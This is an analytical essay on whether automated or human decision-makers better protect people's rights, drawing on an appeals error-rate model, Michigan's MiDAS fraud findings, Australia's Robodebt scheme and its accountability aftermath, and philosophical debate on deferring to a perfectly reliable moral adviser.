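Suppose that 30% of people who receive a wrong decision appeal and 60% of their appeals succeed, while 5% of people who receive a correct decision appeal and 10% of their appeals succeed. The table applies these hypothetical rates to 10,000 people, rounding to whole cases.

| First decision | Wrong at first | Corrected on appeal | Made wrong on appeal | Wrong at the end |
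|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, *e* = 20% | 2,000 | 360 | 40 | 1,680 (16.8%) |
| Machine, *e* = 5% | 500 | 90 | 48 | 458 (4.6%) |
| Machine, *e* = 1% | 100 | 18 | 50 | 132 (1.3%) |

The human system with appeals has a final error rate of 16.8%, compared with 5% for the machine without appeals. Even if reviewers corrected every error that reached them, the human system's rate would still be 14.4%, because 70% of people whose cases were wrongly decided never appeal. If all of them appealed but reviewers still caught only 60% of the errors, the rate would be 8.4%. A human court therefore can't make up for a large disadvantage in accuracy through appeals alone, unless nearly everyone with a good case appeals and nearly all of them win. Asylum seekers who have no lawyers and face short deadlines are far from meeting those conditions.

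The machine's rulings can be appealed too, which reduces its error rate from 5% to 4.6%. On these figures, an asylum seeker who could appeal the machine's ruling to a person would face a lower risk of error than with either a human court or a machine whose ruling is final. Wanting a right of appeal is therefore not a reason to reject a machine.

Appeals reduce errors only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce, which requires the initial error rate *e* to be greater than *qw*/(*pc* + *qw*). With these inputs the threshold is 0.005/0.185, or about 2.7%. Below it, mistaken reversals outnumber justified ones because so few people have an error to correct. Appeals therefore raise the 1% machine's error rate to 1.3%.

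The threshold depends heavily on the reviewers. If they wrongly reversed 20% of the sound decisions appealed to them instead of 10%, appeals would push the error rate of the machine that errs 5% of the time slightly above 5%. Huq makes a similar point by citing the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 work began a long line of research in which adding human review to a simple statistical tool tended to produce more mistakes. But an appeal can also bring in facts that the tool never had, which makes it much more useful than a second opinion on the same file. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the Michigan agency's decision in 41% of all their cases, and the agency says that hearings often produced facts it had not seen.

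The formula also counts every error equally. In a fraud case, a false accusation can lead to someone losing their home, while a wrongly successful appeal costs the state some money. Only accused people appeal, so every error that appeals correct is a false accusation, and every error they create is a wrongly successful appeal. If one false accusation is as bad as ten wrongly successful appeals, the threshold falls from 2.7% to about 0.3%. A state could therefore have good reason to keep appeals even if they increased the number of mistakes.

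### What the formula leaves out

An error no longer counts in the formula once it is corrected, but the harm it did to the person may last. Carr reports that people accused by MiDAS lost homes and vehicles, went bankrupt, and kept failing credit checks long after the agency fixed the system. Bauserman went without his refund until the agency voided its findings. An appeal protects people much better if the state has to wait for the result before it takes their money.

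Appeals also help reveal system-wide faults. Lawyers and advocates in Michigan noticed a sudden rise in fraud appeals, according to a document published by the Maryland General Assembly. When their clients challenged the findings, the state could not produce evidence to support them. Under the formula, each successful appeal corrected one error, but a series of them suggested that thousands of other people had the same problem. Even someone who gets the right result from a machine whose decisions are final may want other people to be able to appeal, because their cases could expose a fault that would affect her next time.

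Discovering the fault is only useful if it leads someone to change the rule. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) breaks down the 6,872 findings the agency had by then reversed among cases that involved staff. It attributes 72% of these reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so it did not have to establish what each claimant had actually earned. A ban on averaging would have prevented nearly three-quarters of these errors without any appeals. In another 22.5% of the reversals, the agency had obtained new information from the claimant or considered evidence that arrived after its decision, so correcting those errors required somebody to look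 at the individual case.

An appeal ruling does not automatically change the rule, however. Appeal bodies may decide only the case in front of them, and officials can disregard rulings they dislike, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

People also care about being heard. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the court order limited the Michigan settlement to people who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to present evidence in their defence "or otherwise be heard". According to the order, every claim arose from this lack of due process. A false accusation alone was not enough to qualify. The payments also covered financial loss and hardship, so they don't show how much the hearing itself was worth, but the law did treat the missing hearing as a separate wrong.

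This argument for appeals would still hold below the 2.7% threshold, but it depends on a real hearing. Bauserman could send in a protest, but nobody considered it before the state took his refund. A reviewer who routinely confirms the computer's output would be no better, and European courts and regulators have had to consider what counts as more than a token human review.

### Appeals or audits?

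Huq doubts that individual appeals are the right remedy for bad automated decisions, partly because they can make results less accurate, as when wealthy parents in the imaginary school system get deserved low marks raised. Huq also thinks appeals can be unfair. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams for 175,000 students because of the pandemic and estimated their grades, partly from data on earlier years. Students could not appeal the predicted part of their grades. Huq thinks that if they had been able to, families with more money and confidence would probably have appealed more often. Appeals would also have left in place any unearned high grades given to students at wealthier schools, since students have little reason to appeal a grade that is too high.

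The formula shows how this could happen even with a machine that treats both groups alike. Suppose 20% of decisions are wrong for both rich and poor people, and 60% of the wronged rich people appeal but only 10% of the wronged poor people do. If appeals succeed 60% of the time and create no new errors, they lower the error rate to 12.8% for the rich but only to 18.8% for the poor, creating a gap of six percentage points.

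Unequal use of appeals is worse when the decision distributes something limited, such as university places, because a rich student's successful appeal may take a place from a poorer one. When Bauserman cleared his name of fraud, no other claimant became more likely to be accused. Unequal use of appeals is still unfair in fraud cases, but abolishing them would make some people worse off without helping any poorer claimants. Free lawyers, clear notices and longer deadlines would address the unfairness more directly.

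Huq proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine, which regulators would enforce mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. They would ask whether the system's design produced many errors, which groups bore them, and whether the designers could justify their choices given the best technology available. This approach would have suited MiDAS well. An auditor who checked 20 of its automated findings at random could have expected about 17 to be false, and the audit would not have depended on any claimant opening a letter, meeting a deadline or finding a lawyer.

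Michigan did have audits, but the Auditor General's criticisms of MiDAS came in 2016, after the agency had turned off the automatic findings and Bauserman had sued. An audit published in January 2017 was at least the fifth since 2011 to criticise the agency, the Associated Press reported. Before MiDAS, the Auditor General had faulted the agency for missing overpayments, and this criticism was part of the pressure to automate. If auditors look mainly for money paid to the wrong people, an agency can improve its results by accusing more people of fraud. A useful audit has to measure both false accusations and payments to fraudsters, since the same agency paid fraudsters billions of dollars during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan.

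Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest automated decisions in addition to general regulation. They ground it in the American tradition of due process and note that the European Union already recognises such a right. Michigan's experience supports combining the two. The agency's review of all 62,784 unappealed cases reached people whom appeals had missed. The agency had committed to reviewing these cases in a settlement with people who had sued it, so individual challenges led to something close to the systematic check that Huq wants.

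Kaminski and Urban distinguish four types of right to contest, depending on whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and whether it focuses on procedure or gives people substantive rights. In MiDAS cases, a procedural rule might give claimants 60 days to appeal, while a procedural standard might promise them a fair opportunity to respond. A substantive rule might forbid fraud findings based on averaged wages, and a substantive standard might require convincing evidence of intent. Michigan had a long appeals process, but a claimant who failed to start it in time faced a finding for which the agency might have no evidence. More levels of appeal would not have helped her, but a ban on treating silence as proof of fraud would have.

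### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A person who gets a hearing still needs grounds to challenge the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes contestability from recourse, which is advice on getting a better decision by changing one's circumstances. For example, a rejected borrower might be told to pay off a debt and apply again. That advice is useful if the rejection was right, but a claimant accused of lying last year cannot change what she did, and she shouldn't have to if she told the truth.

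The paper ranks the two grounds for appeal described earlier, misjudged evidence and wrong facts, above two weaker levels of objection. The table lists the levels from weakest to strongest.

| What the person can show | What it would mean for a rejected borrower |
|---|---|
| The model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near her case | It misjudges the risk of some similar borrowers |
| Some decision near her case is unwarranted | It wrongly accepts or rejects a similar borrower |
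| Her own decision is unwarranted by the evidence about her | Her true record does not justify a rejection |
| Her own decision is wrong in fact | She would have repaid the loan |

Common methods of explaining a model's output reach only the two weakest levels. Suppose an explanation shows that the borrower would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That is strange enough to suggest a fault in the model, but the fault may affect only people who ask for larger loans, so her rejection may still be correct. The explanation gives the bank good reason to investigate its model, but not to approve her loan.

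Three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing the decision in her own case. The bank may have *incorrect information* about her that, once corrected, would change the result. It may have *neglected evidence* that would outweigh the rest. Or there may be *predictive multiplicity*, where equally well-supported models give different results for her, so the bank has no sound basis for relying on the one that rejected her. She is then like an asylum seeker whose result depends on which Miami judge hears the case, except that she can prove her result depends on the choice of model by running the others on the same file.

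Predictive multiplicity is hard to apply to MiDAS because the system followed hand-written rules instead of learning from data, but the other two kinds of evidence do apply. The cook's weekly payslips would show that the averaged wages were wrong, and a record of a phone call to correct an honest mistake could rebut an inference of fraud. To use this evidence, claimants had to know what the agency believed about them, but the new questionnaire left out the factual details of the accusation that the old one had included.

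One plaintiff in the federal case accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. She later signed a judgment in her bankruptcy admitting fraud, so the accusation may have been true. MiDAS still had no grounds for it, because it had inferred her intent from her failure to answer a form sent to an address where she no longer lived. She could fairly have demanded that the agency withdraw the finding until it had evidence, even if a proper investigation would have reached the same conclusion.

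All of these objections are that decision-makers failed to meet their own standards. They could help a claimant show that she had not committed fraud, or that the agency had no good reason to think she had, but they would not help someone who had committed a minor fraud and thought a penalty of four times the overpayment was unjust. She would be objecting to the law itself, and a reviewer who could only check whether the agency had applied it correctly would have to reject her appeal.

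## Australia's Robodebt: who was accountable for automated debts

Robodebt is a difficult case for the view that human decisions are preferable partly because someone has to answer for them. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a computer system to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients without a proper legal basis. Ministers and officials designed, approved and defended the scheme, but investigators took until 2026 to decide which of them had acted corruptly.

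### How the system calculated a debt

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight, so recipients have to report their fortnightly earnings. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal body that investigates corrupt officials, describes how Robodebt checked these reports against the tax office's figure for the whole year. The system divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the average with what they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, the department demanded repayment.

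Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000 in total. She then has no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each and to have been entitled to only $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

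A worker who earned a steady wage and reported it honestly would have no gap between the two figures. A gap therefore meant that someone had either under-reported their earnings or earned unevenly, and the calculation could not show which. Michigan's MiDAS had the same flaw, but it averaged earnings over a quarter instead of a year.

The fruit picker could clear herself with payslips if she still had them, but the department pursued overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year. Its letters also did not explain the basis for the debts, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so people could not easily tell what they had to disprove. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law professor Terry Carney (2026) identifies this reversal of the burden of proof as part of what made the scheme unlawful. The law required the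 government to prove a debt, and an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,000 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and reducing later benefits. Carney gives higher figures of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. Some recipients did owe money once officials recalculated their debts properly, but the government had no right to claim it based on averages alone.

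The government eventually cancelled the debts and promised to repay what it had wrongly recovered. A class action settlement in 2021 added about $112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then revealed new documents, and two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

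Beach approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. People can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach referred to many documented cases of such deaths.

About 125,000 people have registered, SBS reports. The compensation money must also cover $35 million for the company that funded the litigation, leaving an average of about $3,500 per registered person. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the funder had gone to the appeals court. One objector to the settlement complained that anyone seeking more than a fixed payment had to prove harm from a time when they could least afford to see a doctor.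 Administrators expect to finish the individual payments in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

### The legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. Officials at Human Services had set out the idea in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to a timeline in the legal magazine LSJ. That November, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, which required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income.

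In a February 2015 minute, officials warned Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, that the law would have to change. He signed the minute and told the departments to develop the proposal, including the necessary legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they left out any mention of averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25.

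The warning disappeared because Social Services believed the plan had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled two Social Services officers by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. He knew averaging would be central to it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, accepted the assurance from Human Services and later discovered it was false.

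The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask the obvious question of why the legal warning had vanished within weeks. The anti-corruption investigators disagreed, arguing that the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio and that ministers had to rely on their departments' checks. They accepted his evidence that he had not asked officials to avoid legislation. Their reasoning may be fair to Morrison, but it also shows how a minister can formally take responsibility for a proposal without being personally at fault for its flaws.

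Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, was already looking into it. Wilson knew that Human Services had broken its assurance, but she intentionally misled the Ombudsman rather than disclose this. The Ombudsman's April report raised no concern about whether the scheme was lawful, and the Royal Commission found that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The debts resumed and continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised against averaging in September 2019.

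### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could examine all the evidence and replace the department's decision with their own. Carney was one of the members who ruled in 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal made many such rulings, but each settled only the case before it.

Human Services could have accepted the tribunal's reasoning and changed the scheme, or appealed if it disagreed, but it did neither. With an appeal, a court might have settled the question for everyone. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would also have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out. The fruit picker could not have taken the case further after winning, because a person whose debt the tribunal has cancelled has nothing to appeal. Accepting such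 losses without appealing therefore helped the department keep the scheme running.

Some of the failure was disorganisation. The Royal Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and telling senior staff about important ones, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Human tribunal members were judging individual cases and giving reasons, but the people who could change the rule did not have to respond.

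A similar dispute arose after Robodebt, when the tribunal cast doubt in August 2024 on how Social Services was recalculating a different group of debts. The department announced in October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. A department may reasonably think a tribunal is wrong, but unless a court decides between them, the department is in effect judging its own case.

### What happened to the officials

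The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report. The table lists the Royal Commission's main findings against them and the results of the later investigation, published in March 2026.

| Person | Royal Commission's finding | Corrupt conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew the Cabinet proposal hid averaging and did not correct it | Yes, serious |
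| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Yes, serious |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice that executives did not want | No |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Helped mislead Cabinet and stopped a request for legal advice | No |
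| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No |

The anti-corruption body initially decided, in April 2024, not to investigate. Its inspector later found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred to it. A former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, and a deputy commissioner began the investigation in April 2025.

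Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission can compel people to answer questions, but key admissions it obtained are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. Both had already retired from the public service. The investigators agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of the departments of the other four, but stressed that serious maladministration is not the same as corruption.

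Renée Leon, who ran Human Services from September 2017, was not among the six. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that she had breached public service rules 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. By then she was running a university. The Royal Commission had anticipated such cases and recommended a power to make disciplinary declarations against former officials.

Staff who speak up may also face retaliation. In *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, Neilson (2026) reports that a staff member at Services Australia, formerly Human Services, alleges she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

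### Many hands

The *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Robodebt involved two departments, their lawyers, several ministers, a Cabinet committee and the tax office. Social Services relied on what Human Services told it, the minister relied on Social Services, and Cabinet relied on the minister, so each could blame somebody else.

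The problem has two versions, which call for different remedies. Outsiders may be unable to find out who did what, or they may know what everyone did and find that nobody did enough to deserve much blame. Robodebt was at least partly the first kind. When Justice Murphy approved the 2021 settlement, he thought there was little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained thousands of documents, and the anti-corruption hearings took another 35 days. Investigators could then trace the false Cabinet proposal partly to what Withnell had told two colleagues.

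Missing records left other questions unanswered. Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to report on the scheme and paid the full fee, but never received the final report. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to provide one. The anti-corruption investigators asked PwC for evidence of such an instruction, but the eight documents PwC produced contained no mention of one.

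Many people made Robodebt worse because they were rushed, ignorant of the law or reluctant to upset their superiors. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure from a deputy secretary and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. Failings like these can together cause a disaster even if none of them amounts to corruption. Giving one person the duty to confirm that the scheme was lawful would have helped, because that person could not have claimed that somebody else was checking.

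### Was there a responsibility gap?

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine causes harm in a way that no human could control or foresee, so nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 in relation to machines that learn. If a program develops its own rules from data, its builders may not know how it will act, and its operators may be unable to intervene.

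Robodebt left no such gap. Dividing by 26 is easy to understand, and lawyers had explained in advance why it would produce wrong debts. Paul Henman wrote in the title of a 2025 article, which Carney cites, that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure". In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the economist Nataliya Ilyushina similarly blamed humans' poor judgment about the machine's limits.

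Holding officials accountable for a learning system's mistakes would be harder, since they might honestly say they had not foreseen them. But they would still have chosen to use the system, and if they could neither predict nor check how it treated people, they could fairly be blamed for using it to take people's income. A gap in accountability would remain only for mistakes that careful testing and monitoring could not have caught.

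### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for situations in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The blame placed on that person protects the system and the organisation behind it, just as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. A safety driver might be in this position if a self-driving car gives them control a second before a collision.

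Withnell and Wilson do not fit the description, because they held senior posts and had full control over whether to mislead their colleagues or the Ombudsman. The corruption findings may still seem unsatisfactory because they stopped below the heads of department and the minister, but that is a different problem from blaming people who had no real choice.

Benefit recipients had no control over the calculation, but the government treated the calculation's errors as their debts unless they could prove otherwise. Ministers also talked about welfare fraud and honest mistakes together, which made people whom the system had wronged look like cheats.

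Adding a human to an automated system can create a crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for a result they had no power to change. Suppose Human Services had told a junior official to approve 200 averaged debts a day. The fruit picker's letter would have had a name on it, but the official would have had about two minutes per case and no authority to reject the method. Giving someone the power to decide matters more than putting their name on the decision. An April 2026 opinion piece (The New Daily, 2026) criticised newer automated assessments in which even a reviewer can only order a fresh assessment and let the system decide again. A reviewer in that position could be blamed in the same way.

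### Would a named official have stopped it?

It would have been better if an official had judged each case, stated the evidence for the debt and signed the decision. The official handling the fruit picker's case would have had an annual total, her fortnightly reports and no evidence that any report was false. To claim $5,850, the official would have had to ask her employer for payslips or knowingly sign a claim without evidence.

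The best argument that automation contributed to the lack of accountability is that it let officials claim a debt without anyone asking whether that particular person owed it. It also allowed the scheme to grow. Officials planned 866,857 interventions. If each had taken a person three hours, and a full-time official works 1,600 hours a year, they would have taken more than 1,600 years of staff time. Having a person review each case properly would have reduced the expected savings, and someone would have had to explain why.

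The tribunal is evidence that individual judgment can work. When members such as Carney looked at particular debts, they repeatedly noticed the missing evidence. But they were independent, knew the law and had to give reasons. An official whose manager wanted savings might have approved the same debts anyway. Staff on Michigan's fraud cases made thousands of false findings because they had to follow the same rules as the computer. Within Human Services, people with far more authority than a caseworker knew of the legal doubts and let the scheme continue.

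A named official would probably have helped only if the official could refuse to sign without being punished. Under those conditions, the argument for human judgment is strong, at least for a scheme like Robodebt. But Robodebt calculated debts badly, so even someone who wants whichever decision-maker is better, human or machine, would have rejected it. The case therefore does not show that a human should replace a more accurate machine.

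### Holding the deployer accountable

The opposite conclusion is that human involvement does not guarantee accountability, because humans were in charge of Robodebt throughout and still avoided answering for what they did. A combination of duties, records and sanctions makes people answer for their decisions, and all of these can apply to an organisation that deploys a machine.

The class action gives some support to this view. Its original claims included unjust enrichment, under which the government could have to return money it had no right to take, whatever its officials had been thinking. The later claim of misfeasance in public office was harder to prove, because the claimants would have had to show that particular officials knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The case settled, so no court will decide whether they did. Beach thought, however, that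 if the officials had committed misfeasance, holding the government liable for it would have been "smooth sailing".

A law could therefore make the deployer pay for unlawful automated decisions without requiring each victim to find the person at fault. It could also require deployers to keep the records that investigators lacked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments attach to each proposal any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation, document important decisions, and publish the rules and algorithms they use. It also recommended a clear way for people to seek review and a body with the power to audit automated decisions, since an auditor with Robodebt's formula could have quickly found the fruit picker's problem.

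One weakness of institutional penalties is that taxpayers pay them. The $548.5 million will not come from anyone who misled Cabinet or the Ombudsman, so personal sanctions are still necessary for deliberate wrongdoing. Compensation also doesn't make anyone answerable for an individual debt. The government can admit that the scheme was unlawful and pay the fruit picker, but no official can explain to her the decision that she owed $5,850, because no official made it.

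In February 2026, the government told the anti-corruption investigators that it had carried out the recommendations on legal advice for Cabinet proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. It had earlier committed only to considering a legal framework and an auditor for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The New Daily reported in April 2026 that neither existed.

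## The perfectly reliable moral adviser: does a decision-maker need moral understanding?

The systems in Michigan and Australia made so many mistakes that we can reject them without a theory of moral judgment. To see whether anything is missing when the decisions are correct, suppose an immigration official can consult an adviser whose moral verdicts are always right. She sends it an applicant's file and asks whether it would be wrong to refuse him asylum. It answers yes or no and never gives a reason. The law leaves the decision to her discretion, so the only open question is moral, and she knows the adviser has never made a mistake. Should she follow its answer if she can't see why it is right?

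Following the adviser would be moral deference. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a similar adviser, an app that answers any moral question. Many people feel that someone who relied on such an app to guide her life would lack something, though they wouldn't object to her using a perfectly accurate map. Philosophers disagree about what she lacks and how much it matters. Most of their examples concern private individuals, such as a woman wondering whether to give up meat. The official, however, has power over somebody else, which makes her mistakes worse and may also give that person a claim to an explanation.

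### What moral understanding consists of

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose a man has fled persecution in his home country but is also a citizen of a second country, where he would be safe. The official refuses him asylum, and this is morally permissible because he already has a state that will protect him. On Hills's account, she understands why it is permissible if she believes that it is, believes that this is the reason, and can do six things in suitable circumstances:

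1. Follow the explanation when a colleague gives it.
2. Explain it in her own words.
3. Conclude that refusing him is permissible when she learns about his second citizenship.
4. Draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a woman who isn't a citizen of a safe country but has a permanent right to live in one.
5. Pick out the second citizenship as the reason when someone tells her only that refusing him is permissible.
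6. Pick out the right reason in the similar case when someone tells her only the conclusion.

An official who had only memorised a rule to refuse people with two passports would get similar cases wrong. She would refuse a man whose second country was about to hand him back to the government he fled, because she wouldn't see that a second passport matters only as a route to safety. Even if someone told her the reason, she might not be able to apply it. Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as being able to swim, which people acquire mainly by practice.

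Moral understanding is different from infallibility. An official can understand why a refusal is permissible only if it is permissible, but an official who understands one kind of case may still misjudge another, or overlook a fact such as a second passport at the end of a long day. An official who always followed the perfect adviser would never be wrong, but might not understand why any of the decisions were right.

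Some philosophers doubt that understanding is separate from knowledge. Howell points out that knowing why something is wrong also requires abilities, though perhaps fewer than understanding does. The official has the same problem whoever is right, because a one-word verdict gives her neither the reason nor the ability to use it.

### Why understanding might matter

One reason understanding is valuable is that it enables people to judge new cases correctly. Even an official who can consult a perfect adviser every time needs a good deal of understanding to know which facts to collect, because the adviser has only the file she sends. If she doesn't see why it matters whether the second country would hand the man over, she may never ask him about it, and the adviser will then give a correct verdict on incomplete facts.

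Hills also thinks people need understanding to act for the right reasons. Kant described two shopkeepers who give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought only the first one's action had moral worth. Hills adds a well-meaning shopkeeper who gives the correct change because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. On this view, a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly and not through other people's judgments.

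Hills reports that the philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the patient has a good reason to take it, and Markovits thinks moral advice can work in the same way. Hills replies that this blurs the difference between the doctor, who responds to the evidence about the medicine, and the patient, who responds to the doctor. Howell accepts that there may be nothing wrong with acting on moral advice, but he thinks the trouble lies in the person's character, because she may hold the correct belief without the feelings and habits that normally go with it. Hills doubts that this problem is specific to deference, since a person can also have a moral intuition that moves her very little.

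In an earlier paper, Hills wrote that people have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts". In her 2013 article she allows more exceptions. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't may do better not to start. Similarly, people whose moral judgment is poor may do better to find someone reliable and do what that person says. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he can't see why. An official who has learned that she tends to disbelieve applicants from one region is in much the same position as Peter.

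Moral worth and virtue also mostly reflect well on the official, and make no obvious difference to the man whose case she decides. If she wrongly refuses him, he will take little comfort in knowing that she thought it through for herself.

### The case for deferring

David Enoch (2014), in *Moral Deference*, argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If someone else is more likely to be right, deferring to them can therefore be admirable and sometimes obligatory. Enoch connects this argument to the wider debate about how people should act when they are uncertain what they ought to do, as Judge Mann was.

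The argument is strongest for rights decisions, because the official's mistakes wrong other people. Suppose that on her own she would decide 100 out of 1,000 cases wrongly, refusing 60 people who were entitled to asylum and accepting 40 who were not. If she ignores the perfect adviser to exercise her own understanding, those 60 people are denied refuge for the sake of her moral achievement. By contrast, someone who insists on working out for herself whether to give up a career on principle suffers most of the consequences if she gets it wrong.

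Even philosophers who see value in not deferring accept much of this. Howell allows that the risk of acting wrongly may almost always outweigh that value. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that deference can be less than ideal even when the alternative is no better. If the official can't see the reason for a verdict, ignoring the verdict won't help her see it.

Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is no general problem with deferring on moral questions, because people do it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more, because their own interests might bias them. People also ask for advice because others are better at noticing certain wrongs, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. An immigration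 official may need advice for both reasons. Her manager may want her to grant fewer claims, and she may have seen too few cases to recognise an unusual form of persecution.

Hills distinguishes advice, which people weigh critically before they make up their own minds, from testimony, which they simply believe. Sliwa thinks further reflection can be a mistake, because a biased person who thinks again may talk herself out of good advice. Reconsidering can be a mistake even when the adviser is imperfect. Suppose an official is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000 and her adviser in 20, that each case has two possible answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Only the official will be wrong in 98 cases, only the adviser in 18, and both in two. When they disagree, the adviser is right 98 times out of 116, or 84% of the time. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will make the same 100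 errors she would have made without it. Overruling helps only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is more likely than the adviser to be right.

Sliwa argues that where deference looks bad, some other fault explains why. In one case, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. We are disturbed that he needs to ask, but given that he doesn't know, asking is the best thing he can do. In another, a woman always asks her mother for moral advice so that she can blame her mother if things go wrong. An official who consulted the adviser for that reason would be avoiding answerability, which is a good reason to criticise the official but not to distrust the adviser.

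Sliwa's remaining explanation is a bigger problem for real advisers. She thinks people can't settle a controversial question by trusting one generally reliable friend, because another equally reliable friend might have said the opposite. The same is true of a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. Many moral questions in asylum cases, such as how much danger a state may expect someone to live with, are controversial. The imaginary adviser avoids this problem only because we assumed it is always right.

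### The reasons owed to the applicant

Enoch's duty concerns the risk of acting wrongly, but the man may be owed an explanation as well as a correct result. If the official refuses him because the adviser said to, and he asks why, she can only tell him that the adviser is never wrong. He doesn't know whether his second passport, something in his past or a detail of his story counted against him, so he can't correct a mistake about it or tell whether his sister should bother to apply.

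Officials already rely on expertise that they can't explain, as when a judge accepts a DNA paternity test without understanding the chemistry. But the test establishes one fact, and the judge can still say why it matters who the child's father is, whereas the adviser's verdict replaces the judge's whole argument. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes the philosopher Robert Hopkins, who thinks people may be able to learn moral truths from others while some further norm forbids them to rely on what they learn. A duty to give reasons to people whose rights are at stake would be such a norm.

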